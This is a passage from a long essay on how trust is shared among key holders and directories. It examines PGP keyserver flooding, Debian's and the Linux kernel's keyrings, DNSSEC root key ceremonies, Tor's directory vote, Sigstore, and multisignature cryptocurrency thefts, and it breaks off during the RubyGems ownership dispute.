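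PGP users published their signatures on a network of keyservers run by volunteers that used a program called SKS. Its designers feared that governments would force operators to remove or replace keys, so the servers copied everything to one another and never deleted anything. Anyone could upload a key in anyone's name, or attach a signature to anyone's key.

Sequoia PGP's *Hagrid* (2019) describes the result as "effectively a garbage pile", which people nevertheless used like a telephone book. In 2014, two researchers showed the danger by making a counterfeit of every key in the core. Each counterfeit had the same name and short identification number as the original, and the counterfeits had signed one another. Someone later uploaded them to the keyservers. Anna's trust settings would have protected her, but they would not have protected someone who searched for a name and took the first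 result.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers flooded the keys of two prominent OpenPGP contributors, Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, with worthless signatures. Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 on his key, which had grown to 17 megabytes, and more than twice as many on Hansen's. GnuPG usually could no longer import Gillmor's key from a keyserver, so his contacts might not have known if he had revoked it. On a computer that already had the flooded key, checking his signature on software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen warned that there was no reason to expect the attackers to stop at two keys.

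The attack counts as blocking rather than capture because the attackers never gained control of a key. Neal (2019) explained that the keyserver operators could not stop it without redesigning SKS. The servers could stay synchronised only if they all applied the same filters, and nobody had the authority to impose any. Developers had known about the weakness for years, and someone had already attached about 5,000 junk signatures to another developer's key. The public logs of website certificates don't delete entries either, but they accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority, which keeps out this kind of junk.

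GnuPG's developers acted alone. On 9 July, Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced that the program would by default ignore other people's signatures on keys from keyservers. Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)* (2019) reproduces a note in which Werner Koch, GnuPG's principal author, acknowledged that this made keyservers unusable for the web of trust. He may not have regretted it much. According to a reader's comment at LWN (2019), he had called the web "inherently broken" two years earlier, partly because it did not scale and published a record of who had met whom. The change broke the software installer of Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, according to Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*. Arch's developers patched their copy of GnuPG the next day.

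Gillmor recommended switching to keys.openpgp.org, a directory that had opened earlier that June. It lists a key under an email address only after someone with access to the mailbox has confirmed it, and it allows one key per address. It does not publish signatures by other people, mainly because of spam. zerokspot's *Signed GPG keys and keyservers* (2019) describes discovering this after signing a key, when the new signature was missing from the copy that everyone downloaded.

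Within three months, Debian and several popular encryption programs had made keys.openpgp.org their default, and people had confirmed more than 70,000 email addresses, according to *Three months later*. The directory checks only that someone controls an address, much as a basic certificate authority does. The choice of default also affects people who did not make it. The email provider Proton began looking up keys in the directory automatically, then stopped after people complained about receiving encrypted mail unexpectedly. One of them had uploaded a key only for signing software.

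The directory has since gained a constitution and an elected board, and in 2026 its governing body became *The OpenPGP Organization*, which also oversees the OpenPGP website. The older keyservers are moving in the same direction, with plans that include email checks and better tools for deleting and blocking keys (Gallagher, 2025, *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025*).

### Debian's list of developers

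In December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". One reply suggested Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers worldwide. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Debian needs to know who its developers are, because a package one of them uploads may end up on millions of computers. It has no employees and no head office that could issue identity cards. In *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, Wolf and González Quiroga argue that a central authority would not suit such a flat organisation, and that the ordinary web of trust was not enough by itself. Debian solved this by adding a small team of keyring managers, who maintain the official list of developers' keys.

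Existing Debian developers sign a newcomer's key to confirm the person's identity. The key goes on Debian's list only after other members separately judge the newcomer's skills and conduct. Debian's servers accept uploads signed with a listed key, so nobody has to decide whether to trust another key holder marginally. Developers have a strong reason to take part, since they cannot upload packages without a listed key, and they meet at conferences where signing is customary. Wirzenius (2003), in *Are you strongly connected?*, mapped the gaps between developers' keys before one such conference so that people could close them.

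The managers can also make everyone replace weak keys. About nine-tenths of the core keys in Ulrich and colleagues' data were 1,024 bits long or shorter. Experts already considered keys of that length too weak for long-term use, but nobody could make their owners replace them. Debian's managers set a deadline and removed the remaining short keys at the start of 2015. Hundreds of developers lost access until they had a new key with fresh signatures.

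Debian's system still has weaknesses. At Debian's 2006 conference, a developer showed an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country, and few of the people he met objected. Uploading also follows a 1-of-n rule, because any full developer can upload almost any package. Uploads and their signers are public, so Debian relies on other developers to notice a bad upload.

### Replacing the kernel's web of trust

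The developers of the Linux kernel built their own web of trust after intruders broke into their main website, kernel.org, in 2011. One participant in the *kernel.org status* (2011) discussion advised people to find a Debian developer nearby, because exchanging signatures once would almost certainly connect them to the core. Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, objected in the same discussion that checking an identity card could not replace deep personal trust. He was right that a signature does not show whether a person is honest or competent, but the system's defenders needed it only to show that a message came from someone they already knew.

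The Linux kernel's web of trust is more centralised than its name suggests. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* requires a new key to have a signature from at least one person already on the list, so that a chain of signatures leads back to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Administrators add keys by hand and collect routine updates from keys.openpgp.org.

The Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, has been preparing a replacement since 2025. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* says the present system exposes people's relationships and takes too much manual work to extend to thousands of other projects. In the new design, two developers who know each other exchange digital credentials privately. The kernel community then issues each of them a membership credential, limited to one per person. Developers can show membership without disclosing who vouched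 for them by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. They can also replace a key without starting again.

One motive for the new credentials was the XZ attack, in which someone using an invented identity spent about two years becoming a maintainer of a widely used compression tool, then planted a backdoor into other people's computers. The credentials would make it harder for one person to pose as several. They would be less effective against an intelligence agency, which can employ a real person to make friends and write good code for two years. And whoever decides which communities may issue credentials becomes a coordinator.

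At the end of 2025, a kernel.org administrator hoped to have a replacement within a few months. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) announced a session on the project with the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in February 2026. In October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery planned to demonstrate a system they described as ready for kernel.org to adopt, in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (2026). All three speakers came from organisations that are developing or promoting the system. At the end of October, kernel.org's rules still required PGP signatures.

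### Letting users choose their notaries

In 2008, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Perspectives, which checks a website's certificate by asking what other computers see. Three years later the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, an add-on for Firefox that developed the idea and, as Willis (2011), in *Convergence*, reports, was meant to replace certificate authorities completely. A check worked like this:

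1. The browser received a certificate from, say, the user's bank.
2. It asked several *notaries*, servers that the user had chosen, whether the certificate was genuine.
3. Each notary connected to the bank from its own location and compared the certificate it received. A notary could also use other methods.
4. The browser accepted the certificate if enough of the notaries agreed.

This would probably have exposed the interception of Gmail in Iran, because a notary in Germany would have received Google's real certificate. To protect privacy, Convergence relayed each query through another notary, so that one server could identify the user and a different one could identify the website.

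Marlinspike accepted that users have to trust someone, but thought they should be able to change whom they trust, which he called *trust agility*. If a large certificate authority misbehaves, a user who stops trusting it loses access to every website that uses its certificates. But a user can replace a bad notary the same day, and the websites don't have to change anything. A corrupt notary can also mislead only the people who chose it (project's own description, in Help Net Security's *Secure replacement for the Certificate Authority System*).

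Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security at Google, praised Marlinspike's work but declined to build it into the browser. In *Why not Convergence?* (2011), he estimated that 99.99% of Chrome users would never change the default settings, so nearly everyone would use the notaries Chrome came with. Because Chrome would stop working if those notaries failed, Google would end up running them. Chrome would then query Google about the websites people visited, which he considered an unacceptable loss of privacy. He also saw no good way to handle companies' internal websites, which outside notaries cannot reach, or the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, which users must get past before they can reach a notary.

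Langley gave no data for his 99.99%, but his argument would hold even if the figure were much lower. If one user in a hundred chose their own notaries, whoever picked the default would still decide for the other 99. Even the developers of Tails, an operating system for users especially concerned about privacy, had to ask which notaries to include by default.

His objection is weaker against trust agility itself. Browser makers could have used the freedom to switch even if their users never did. Chrome took 19 months to stop trusting Symantec because so many websites depended on its certificates, whereas Google could have replaced a default notary without breaking any website. Removals would have been easier, but browser makers would still have controlled them.

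The security company Qualys supported Convergence by agreeing to run two notaries, which Marlinspike called "a huge help", according to The Register (2011). But running a reliable notary cost money, and users paid nothing. *Merge with Convergence?* reports that a developer who later installed the add-on could not open any secure website, and that the add-on's four built-in notaries appeared to be offline.

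### Difficulty, incentives and missing coordination

The usability studies explain why most beginners gave up on PGP. But Debian's developers have used equally awkward software for decades because it lets them do something they want to do, and most email users had no comparable reason to persist. A new user gained little from the web of trust until other people had signed their key. The people who signed it did the work and revealed whom they had met, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

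Messaging apps removed nearly all of that effort. In 2016, WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion people, using a protocol that Marlinspike had helped design. The app creates each user's keys and fetches other people's keys from the company's servers. Users can compare codes to check that the company has not substituted a key, but those who never do are trusting a central directory.

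The keyservers failed for lack of coordination. Their operators had deliberately made it difficult for anyone to remove a key, so nobody could remove 55,000 junk signatures either. Convergence also had an incentive problem, because it needed a browser maker to choose the default notaries and someone to pay for them. Checking a website from several places spread only after the CA/Browser Forum required certificate authorities to do it. The authorities bear the cost, and most people who benefit have never heard of it.

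The hospital group would face Langley's problem if it let each ward choose which outside body must approve changes to the monitor's alarm threshold. Most wards would keep the default set by the IT department, which would in effect choose its own overseer. It would be better to let the patient-safety body choose, because it has the staff and the motive to do so. That body should also be able to replace a bad approver without replacing the monitor.

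## Systems that require several key holders to agree

A k-of-n rule needs people who keep turning up to sign, often for years and without pay. People have done this for the domain name system's root key, the Tor anonymity network and The Update Framework, a design for distributing software safely. Their actual power depends on who stores the keys and who writes the software that checks the signatures.

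### Who holds the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Internet providers and others run *resolvers*, servers that look up names for their users. A lookup starts from the *root zone*, a file that lists the servers for .com, .nl and every other top-level domain. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, so a resolver can reject a forged answer. Signatures at each level authenticate the keys of the level below, and the chain ends in one root key, whose public half usually comes with the resolver's software.

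Three American organisations share the work. ICANN, a non-profit, coordinates the world's domain names. Its affiliate PTI, which also publishes under the older name IANA, holds the root key and approves changes to the root zone. Verisign, a company, edits the zone under a contract with ICANN and signs it with a second key, which PTI certifies with the root key.

PTI keeps copies of the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The copies are stored in hardware security modules, which can sign without revealing the key. Each site has seven *crypto officers*, volunteers from outside the three organisations, and a module signs only after someone inserts three of the seven officers' smartcards. The cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home a metal key to one box. Seven other volunteers, the *recovery key share holders*, keep their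 own cards wherever they choose. PTI needs five of those cards to decrypt a backup of the root key.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names 14 current officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. PTI chooses them from people who volunteer.

According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), an ordinary signing takes at least seven people in four roles: three officers, a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and two safe controllers. PTI estimates that if 5% of these people are dishonest, the chance of finding a large enough group to collude is below one in a million.

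The officers provide only a small part of that protection. If each has a 5% risk of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven are is 0.38%. Each of the two safe roles has two possible holders, and also requiring a dishonest holder in each role lowers the chance to about one in 28,000. The administrator and the witness have to provide the rest. The people in the safe, administrator and witness roles are all employees or contractors of ICANN or PTI. If the attacker is their employer, they all belong to one trust domain, and the estimate goes back up to 0.38%, the figure for the officers alone.

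### What happens at a signing ceremony

PTI holds a ceremony about four times a year, normally alternating between the sites.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends PTI a file with the public keys that it wants to use in the next quarter, according to Verisign's account in CircleID (2023).
2. On the day, the administrator and the witness together open the secure room.
3. The safe controllers open two safes, one with the modules and one with the deposit boxes.
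4. At least three officers unlock their boxes and take out their smartcards, which are in tamper-evident bags.
5. The administrator connects a module to a laptop that has no network connection, and activates it with the three cards.
6. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the file that the company sent. Everyone compares it with the hash on the screen, and the module signs the keys.
7. The participants switch off the module and seal the equipment in new bags. PTI publishes the video, the script and the software.

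So the officers can check that the module signs the keys Verisign sent. They don't check the entries in the root zone, because PTI approves those separately and Verisign signs them with its own key. If the two organisations agreed to point .fr to the wrong servers, they could do it without an officer's approval.

Small departures from the script are common. An officer wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years without one. Kim Davies, who runs PTI, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that participants may depart from the script as long as witnesses see and record it.

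### A jammed safe and a pandemic

PTI never had to postpone a ceremony in its first ten years. Then on 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff fitting a newer lock to a safe in El Segundo found that the safe would not open. The lock accepted the combination, but its bolt did not move.

A locksmith drilled into the safe for about 20 hours over two days. The work took longer because it triggered the manufacturer's anti-burglary defences. PTI had to keep three officers in town, and Davies worried that they would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, despite spare officers, spare modules and a second site. The existing signatures still had weeks to run, and no internet user noticed anything.

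The pandemic was a harder test, because PTI had spread its officers around the world to make collusion difficult, and they could no longer travel. If nobody signed new keys, resolvers that check signatures would start to fail in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, from least bad to last resort: hold the normal ceremony, hold one with only American officers, hold one with only staff from Los Angeles, or stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

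ICANN chose to hold the ceremony with only staff present. Four officers mailed their box keys to California in tamper-evident bags and watched on video while employees used them, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Staff signed nine months of keys instead of three so nobody would have to travel again that year.

### What ICANN and PTI can do without the volunteers

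ICANN's plan described the sites as "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. The three-of-seven rule therefore has an exception, and PTI and ICANN, the organisations that the officers are supposed to check, decide when it applies. On 6 April 2020, a committee of their representatives rewrote the rules to permit the staff-only plan, and the ICANN board approved it ten days later.

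Staff could also get the cards without the officers' help. PTI had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned, and it considered drilling again in 2020. Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Under Wu and colleagues' four tests, PTI can both change the rule and satisfy it alone.

If PTI loses the root key or suspects a theft, it can also make a new one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) requires PTI to publish a temporary key within 48 hours, made by "the best available means" if there is no time for a ceremony. Resolver operators then normally get at least 30 days to adopt it. If the old key is lost, it cannot sign the new one, so operators have to install the new key by hand. They are independent of ICANN and could refuse a key they found suspicious,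 but most would probably install whatever their software supplier sent them.

The volunteers are mainly there to make it difficult to use the key secretly. Davies wrote that PTI designs primarily against undetected access, because it can replace a key if it knows somebody has accessed it. Drilling a safe sets off sensors and leaves a hole, and a staff-only ceremony would be hard to explain without an emergency. An outside auditor also examines PTI every year, and IANA reported that the root key audit for the period to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions. That run apparently includes 2020, when employees used the officers' keys. PTI had changed its rules by then, and an auditor checks whether PTI followed its rules.

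Both sites and all three organisations are in the United States, so one government could put pressure on all of them. The rules do not address this risk. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the designs on which the US government consulted in 2008, would have given shares of the root key to several organisations. No single organisation could then have produced a signature by drilling into its own safe, but it would have been even harder to arrange an emergency ceremony in April 2020.

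### The key change of October 2026

Changing the root key takes more than a ceremony, because resolvers worldwide must have the new key before PTI stops using the old one. PTI first replaced the key in 2018 and planned to do so again about three years later, but the pandemic and a change of hardware module delayed the second replacement.

PTI published the new key in the root zone on 11 January 2025, alongside the old one. Resolvers that update themselves watch a new key for 30 days and then trust it if the old key has signed it. Among resolvers that report which keys they trust, about 90% had accepted the new key after that wait, according to the LACNIC article, and ICANN put the share at more than 95% in July 2026. Two days before the switch, Huston (2026), in *Rolling the root key*, was still examining how many resolvers had learned the new key.

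The switch took place at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. JPRS does not say how many systems were reported. PTI held its next ceremony in Culpeper on 12 November and plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

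The long timetable makes it hard to replace the key hurriedly or secretly, because everyone can see the new key for months before it takes effect. It would be too slow if someone stole a key, so the emergency plan allows 30 days instead of 21 months.

### Tor's hourly vote

Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called *relays*. A user's program chooses the relays from a public list. Anyone who controlled that list could fill it with their own relays and identify users, so Tor's founders did not want one server to write it.

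As of 2025, nine *directory authorities* wrote the list together. Individuals and small organisations in Europe and North America run these servers, and each holds its own keys. They vote every hour:

1. Each authority tests which relays it can reach. Ten minutes before the hour, it sends the others a signed vote with the relays it would list and its opinion of each, for instance whether a relay is fast or stable.
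2. Two and a half minutes later, it asks for any votes that have not arrived.
3. Five minutes before the hour, it combines the votes by fixed rules. A relay needs a majority to get on the list.
4. It signs the result and exchanges signatures with the others.
5. On the hour, the authorities publish the list. A user's program accepts it only if more than half of the nine have signed, which means five.

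If each authority independently had a 5% chance of being captured in a year, the chance that five would be captured that year would be about 0.003%. The risk is higher for some parts of the list, because only the authorities that rate a given property vote on it. If five authorities rate whether relays tamper with traffic, three captured ones can decide the result, and the honest authorities will sign it.

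Researchers at Purdue University and their colleagues found a worse problem in 2024. A single captured authority could send one vote to four of the honest authorities and a different vote to the other four, so the two groups would compute different lists. The captured authority could sign both, giving each list five valid signatures, and the attacker could show one of them to a chosen victim. A certificate log that shows different users different records poses the same danger, and in both cases the remedy is for people to compare what they have received.

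Agreement can also fail when every authority is honest. If too many votes arrive late, the authorities work from different sets of votes, and no version of the list gets five signatures. Each list is valid for three hours, and most Tor programs will use it for another day. After that, users can no longer connect reliably. In January 2021, heavy traffic overloaded the authorities, and they repeatedly failed to produce a list. Many onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor, went offline within hours because their software required a valid list. The developers then changed the software to allow the same extra day. Purdue researchers calculated in 2025 that an attacker could keep stopping the vote by flooding five authorities for five minutes each hour, at a cost of about $53 a month.

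Each operator keeps a long-term key offline and uses it to certify a working key for three to twelve months, so a stolen working key is easy to replace. Replacing the long-term key, or adding an authority, requires a new version of Tor, because the program contains the list of authorities. Tor's developers therefore act as the coordinator, although they discuss changes with the operators and publish the code.

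In January 2010, attackers broke into two of Tor's then seven directory authorities, too few to control the vote. But one of the two machines also stored Tor's source code, and changing that code would have given them a way around the vote. The intruders seem to have wanted only the machines' bandwidth, and the developers found no changes to the code.

### Software updates that expire

Two of Tor's founders, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, also helped to design The Update Framework, which they presented in 2010 with Justin Samuel and Justin Cappos. They assumed that attackers would sometimes steal keys, and they wanted each theft to do limited damage. The framework therefore has four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

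- **Root** lists the keys for all four roles and says how many signatures each one needs. Several people hold the root keys offline.
- **Targets** lists the software that users may install, with the size and hash of each file.
- **Snapshot** records the current version of every list of software, so that an attacker cannot combine a new list with an old one.
- **Timestamp** points to the latest snapshot and expires after a few days. A server usually signs it automatically.

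Suppose the supplier of the hospital's monitor used this system. Version 12 of the monitor has a flaw that version 13 repairs. An attacker who controls the download server offers version 12, which still has the supplier's genuine signature. An ordinary signature check would accept it. But the hospital's servers have already recorded a newer list, so they reject version 12.

The attacker might instead block the servers from receiving version 13. Then the timestamp expires within days, and the servers can alert someone that they are no longer receiving current information. A thief who also had the timestamp key could keep signing new timestamps for the old version, which would hide the update until somebody noticed. Even so, the thief could not make the servers install anything that the holders of the targets keys had not signed.

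To replace a root key, the holders sign a new root file. The signatures must meet the requirements of both the old file and the new one, so the outgoing holders have to approve their successors. Servers accept the files in order, from version 4 to 5 to 6, which lets a machine that has been off for a year catch up. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if two keys are lost, the remaining three holders can replace them. If three are lost, the remaining two holders cannot sign a valid new file, and the supplier has to reach every server by some other route.

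### Sigstore's five key holders

Sigstore is a free service that helps programmers sign software. It has its own certificate authority, which issues short-lived certificates, and a transparency log that records signatures. A user's program needs the genuine keys of both and gets them through The Update Framework. Five people hold the root keys, and any three of them can sign.

At the first ceremony, which the project streamed in June 2021, two of the five key holders worked at the software company Red Hat, one at Google and two at universities, so no employer could reach three keys. Within a year, one of the Red Hat employees had moved to Google, and the Google employee had left to found a company. Those moves happened to spread the keys across more employers, but a takeover or a few job offers could just as easily have put three key holders under one employer without any change to the keys.

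The holders keep their keys on hardware tokens and can sign from their desks. The files are short enough to read, and anyone can see the proposed change and the signatures on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each root file expires after about six months, so the holders have to sign even when nothing has changed. A holder who has lost a token will find out at the next signing, while the others can still replace it. PTI's recovery key share holders have no such routine, since they use their cards only after a disaster.

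### The three designs compared

| | Root key | Tor | Sigstore (The Update Framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture threshold** | 3 of 7 officers and 4 staff or contractors; staff alone in an emergency or by drilling | 5 of 9 authorities; 1 could get two lists signed in the 2024 attack | 3 of 5 key holders |
| **Blocking threshold** | 5 of 7 officers at each site, or everyone in one staff role, until emergency rules apply | 5 of 9 authorities | 3 of 5 key holders |
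| **Appointing body** | PTI | Tor's developers, in consultation with the operators | The Sigstore project, with signatures from existing holders |
| **Recovery path** | PTI makes a new key, and resolvers adopt it | A new version of Tor | A new root file, or new user software if 3 keys are gone |
| **Evidence left behind** | Video, scripts, access logs, audits | Signed votes and lists, archived every hour | Every root file and its signatures |

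The root key has the most elaborate ceremony, but its officers are the least independent because the operator stores their cards. Its recovery key share holders are more independent, though they cannot stop PTI from making a replacement key. In Tor and Sigstore, the holders keep the keys needed to sign, so an organiser who wanted a signature would have to persuade them or steal their keys.

None of the three thresholds protects the software that checks the signatures. A false root key in a popular resolver program, or a version of Tor that lists nine fake authorities, would bypass the real key holders. Anyone can inspect most of this software. Resolver operators can choose among several programs, but nearly all of Tor's authorities depend on the same program as its users, so one flaw in it could affect all nine.

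The evidence also differs in quality. Anyone can recheck the signatures on a Tor list or a Sigstore root file years later. Video of a root ceremony shows only what the camera recorded, so viewers have to trust PTI's seals and access records for the months between ceremonies.

### Why people agree to hold a key

PTI's officers receive no salary, though they can ask for travel costs and a stipend, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. The work takes one or two trips a year. PTI looks for people with a reputation for integrity and sound judgement, so the job is a mark of respect among network engineers. It picked 35 volunteers in 2010 and relied on them for seven years, and four still serve. PTI may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and can retire anyone after five years. These rules keep the officers available, but they also let PTI quietly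 replace an officer it finds difficult.

Tor's operators take on more work and risk, since they must keep a server running day and night and might attract police attention. In December 2014, the Tor Project warned that someone might soon seize several authorities, but no seizure followed. The operators do it mostly because they care about privacy. Sigstore's holders take part because they or their employers helped build the service and want it to work.

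In all three systems, a holder can be ill or on holiday without stopping the system, and cannot do much harm alone. That probably makes the responsibility easier to accept, and it gives a blackmailer less reason to target any one holder.

The hospital's five key holders would have less prestige and more frequent work. The chief pharmacist and the safety body have professional reasons to care about the alarm threshold, but the ward nurse might see signing as more paperwork after a shift. The group would have to count signing as paid working time and let the nurse keep the token instead of storing it in the IT department's safe.

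## How systems with several key holders have still been captured

Nobody is known to have captured enough key holders to control the DNS root key, Tor's list of relays or Sigstore's root file. But cryptocurrency companies use k-of-n rules to guard very large sums, and in some of the biggest thefts from them, the transactions had every required signature.

### One company with five of nine votes

The company Sky Mavis built Ronin for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin is a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which held their coins on the larger Ethereum blockchain. Nine servers called *validators* checked withdrawals, and the bridge paid out if five signed.

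On 23 March 2022, attackers with five validators' keys withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth roughly $600 million. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how they reached five. Sky Mavis, a game company, ran four of the validators, and the fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation of the game's community. In November 2021 Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with traffic it could not handle, and Axie DAO let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could also get Axie DAO's signature.

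The rule required five of nine validators, but attackers could get all five by compromising one trust domain, Sky Mavis. If each validator had carried an independent 5% risk of capture, the chance of losing at least five would have been about 1 in 30,000. If Sky Mavis as a whole carried the same 5% risk, the chance was 1 in 20. The attackers got in by deceiving a single employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, and the theft went unnoticed for six days because the bridge had no proper monitoring of large withdrawals. Sky Mavis found out when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

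Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the rest and could not always sign. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. If each validator is unavailable 5% of the time, that change raises the chance that too few can sign from 0.003% to about 7%. This may have seemed acceptable while the bridge was closed anyway.

The company also replaced its own validators, planned to have 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually, and promised that withdrawals that large would require human involvement in future. It is doubtful that the small number of validators was the root cause, as the company claimed. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a company that ran ten and had a forgotten permission over one more would have lost everything in the same way. Extra validators help if other organisations run them. Human review of large withdrawals was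 probably the better repair, because it could stop a theft even after the attackers had the signatures they needed.

### Three signers and one false screen

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea, which the bureau had also blamed for the attack on Ronin.

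NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* reports that the money was in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline, and that moving it took at least three signers. The signers reviewed and approved transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company. They thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that the signers had checked they were on the genuine Safe website, and that they all saw the same false display, which showed the correct destination.

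Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, traced it to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's, DL News reported. Safe said the attackers had come in through one of its developers' machines. Bybit's rule required at least three people, but all of them depended on one trust domain, which belonged to a different company.

The signers could also have checked the transaction on the hardware devices that held their keys, each of which had its own screen. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details there. The criticism is fair, but these devices often display a complicated transaction as a long string of code, and few people could tell from it whether the transaction was legitimate.

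Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and changed all its credentials. This makes another break-in less likely, but signers who use only Safe's website could still be deceived if it is compromised again. It would be safer for at least one signer to read the transaction on a separate computer, using another supplier's program. In the hospital, each key holder's token should show the proposed alarm threshold on its own screen. If the key holders read the threshold on a web page that the IT department runs, an administrator could make the page show 70 while they sign for 95.

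An even larger theft followed at Binance in October 2026. The exchange's *Security Incident Update* put losses at about $6.3 billion, of which roughly $3 billion had been frozen. Binance's initial investigation suggested that an attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop, reached an internal service and used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked. It is not clear how many approvals the withdrawals needed, so this may not have been a threshold failure. But if the early findings hold, the attacker got valid signatures by controlling the requests, as the intruder did at DigiNotar.

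### Approvals that never expired

Drift is an exchange on another blockchain, Solana. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could use its administrative powers. On 1 April 2026, attackers took over those powers and removed about $285 million in about 12 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*. Drift confirmed a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

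A signed Solana transaction normally expires within a minute or two. A feature called a *durable nonce* keeps it valid until somebody uses it, which helps companies that need more time because they sign on offline computers. The attackers tricked two council members into signing requests whose real effect was hidden, then saved the approvals. BlockSec reports that the first approvals became useless when the council's membership changed, so the attackers obtained new ones. Once they had control, they loosened the exchange's withdrawal limits, much as the hospital's administrator raised the alarm threshold.

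How the attackers deceived the two members is less certain. Gizmodo's *Crypto Project Details Alleged 6-Month North Korean Intel Op* (2026) reports both Drift's account of a six-month intelligence operation and critics' claims that the Drift team was incompetent or worse. According to index.vn's *North Korea-linked group carried out a six-month operation*, people working for the attackers met Drift's contributors in person, and Drift said that the attackers had compromised contributors rather than the signers directly. If the attackers fooled the two members separately, they had to get past two trust domains, as the rule was meant to ensure. But if one compromised contributor or program misled both, they had to get past only one, and Drift's case resembles Bybit's.

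Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that Drift froze its remaining functions and removed the compromised wallets from the council. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Solana developers to abolish durable nonces in 2027. Attackers would then have to get all their signatures at nearly the same moment. But exchanges and custodians that sign offline would also have to redesign their procedures, even though most of them have never misused the feature.

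A waiting period would be a narrower remedy. The council's decisions took effect immediately, which TRM Labs considered part of the critical vulnerability. If the transfer of control had been delayed by 24 hours, the three members who had not signed would have had a day to notice and cancel it. The council could still have used its emergency powers, such as halting trade, without delay. The hospital could likewise delay any increase in the alarm threshold by a day, during which a single key holder could cancel it, and let decreases take effect at once. Each approval should also name the exact new value and lapse after an hour or so.

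### Who owned the RubyGems account

Ruby programmers install other people's code with two tools, RubyGems and Bundler, which fetch it from the site RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, an American non-profit, runs the site and had paid some of the people who worked on the tools. The tools' source code was in a shared GitHub account. Several long-standing maintainers were owners of that account, and GitHub lets any owner remove the others.

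On 9 September 2025, one maintainer made Ruby Central's director of open source an owner and removed the other maintainers. They got their access back within a week, but Ruby Central removed them again on 18 September, and neither removal involved a stolen key or a forged signature.

Ruby Central said it was protecting Ruby users from attacks on their software supply chain. Criminals had just planted malicious code in popular JavaScript packages, and Ruby Central wanted formal agreements with everyone who had administrative access. It described its sole control as temporary. A board member wrote that without such controls on access, the organisation also risked losing the funding that kept the service running.

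The maintainers called it a hostile takeover. They said Ruby Central operated the website but did not own the tools, which volunteers had built and maintained for years. They also said they had been drafting their own governance rules when they lost access without warning. Ellen Dash, who had worked on RubyGems for about a decade, resigned in protest.

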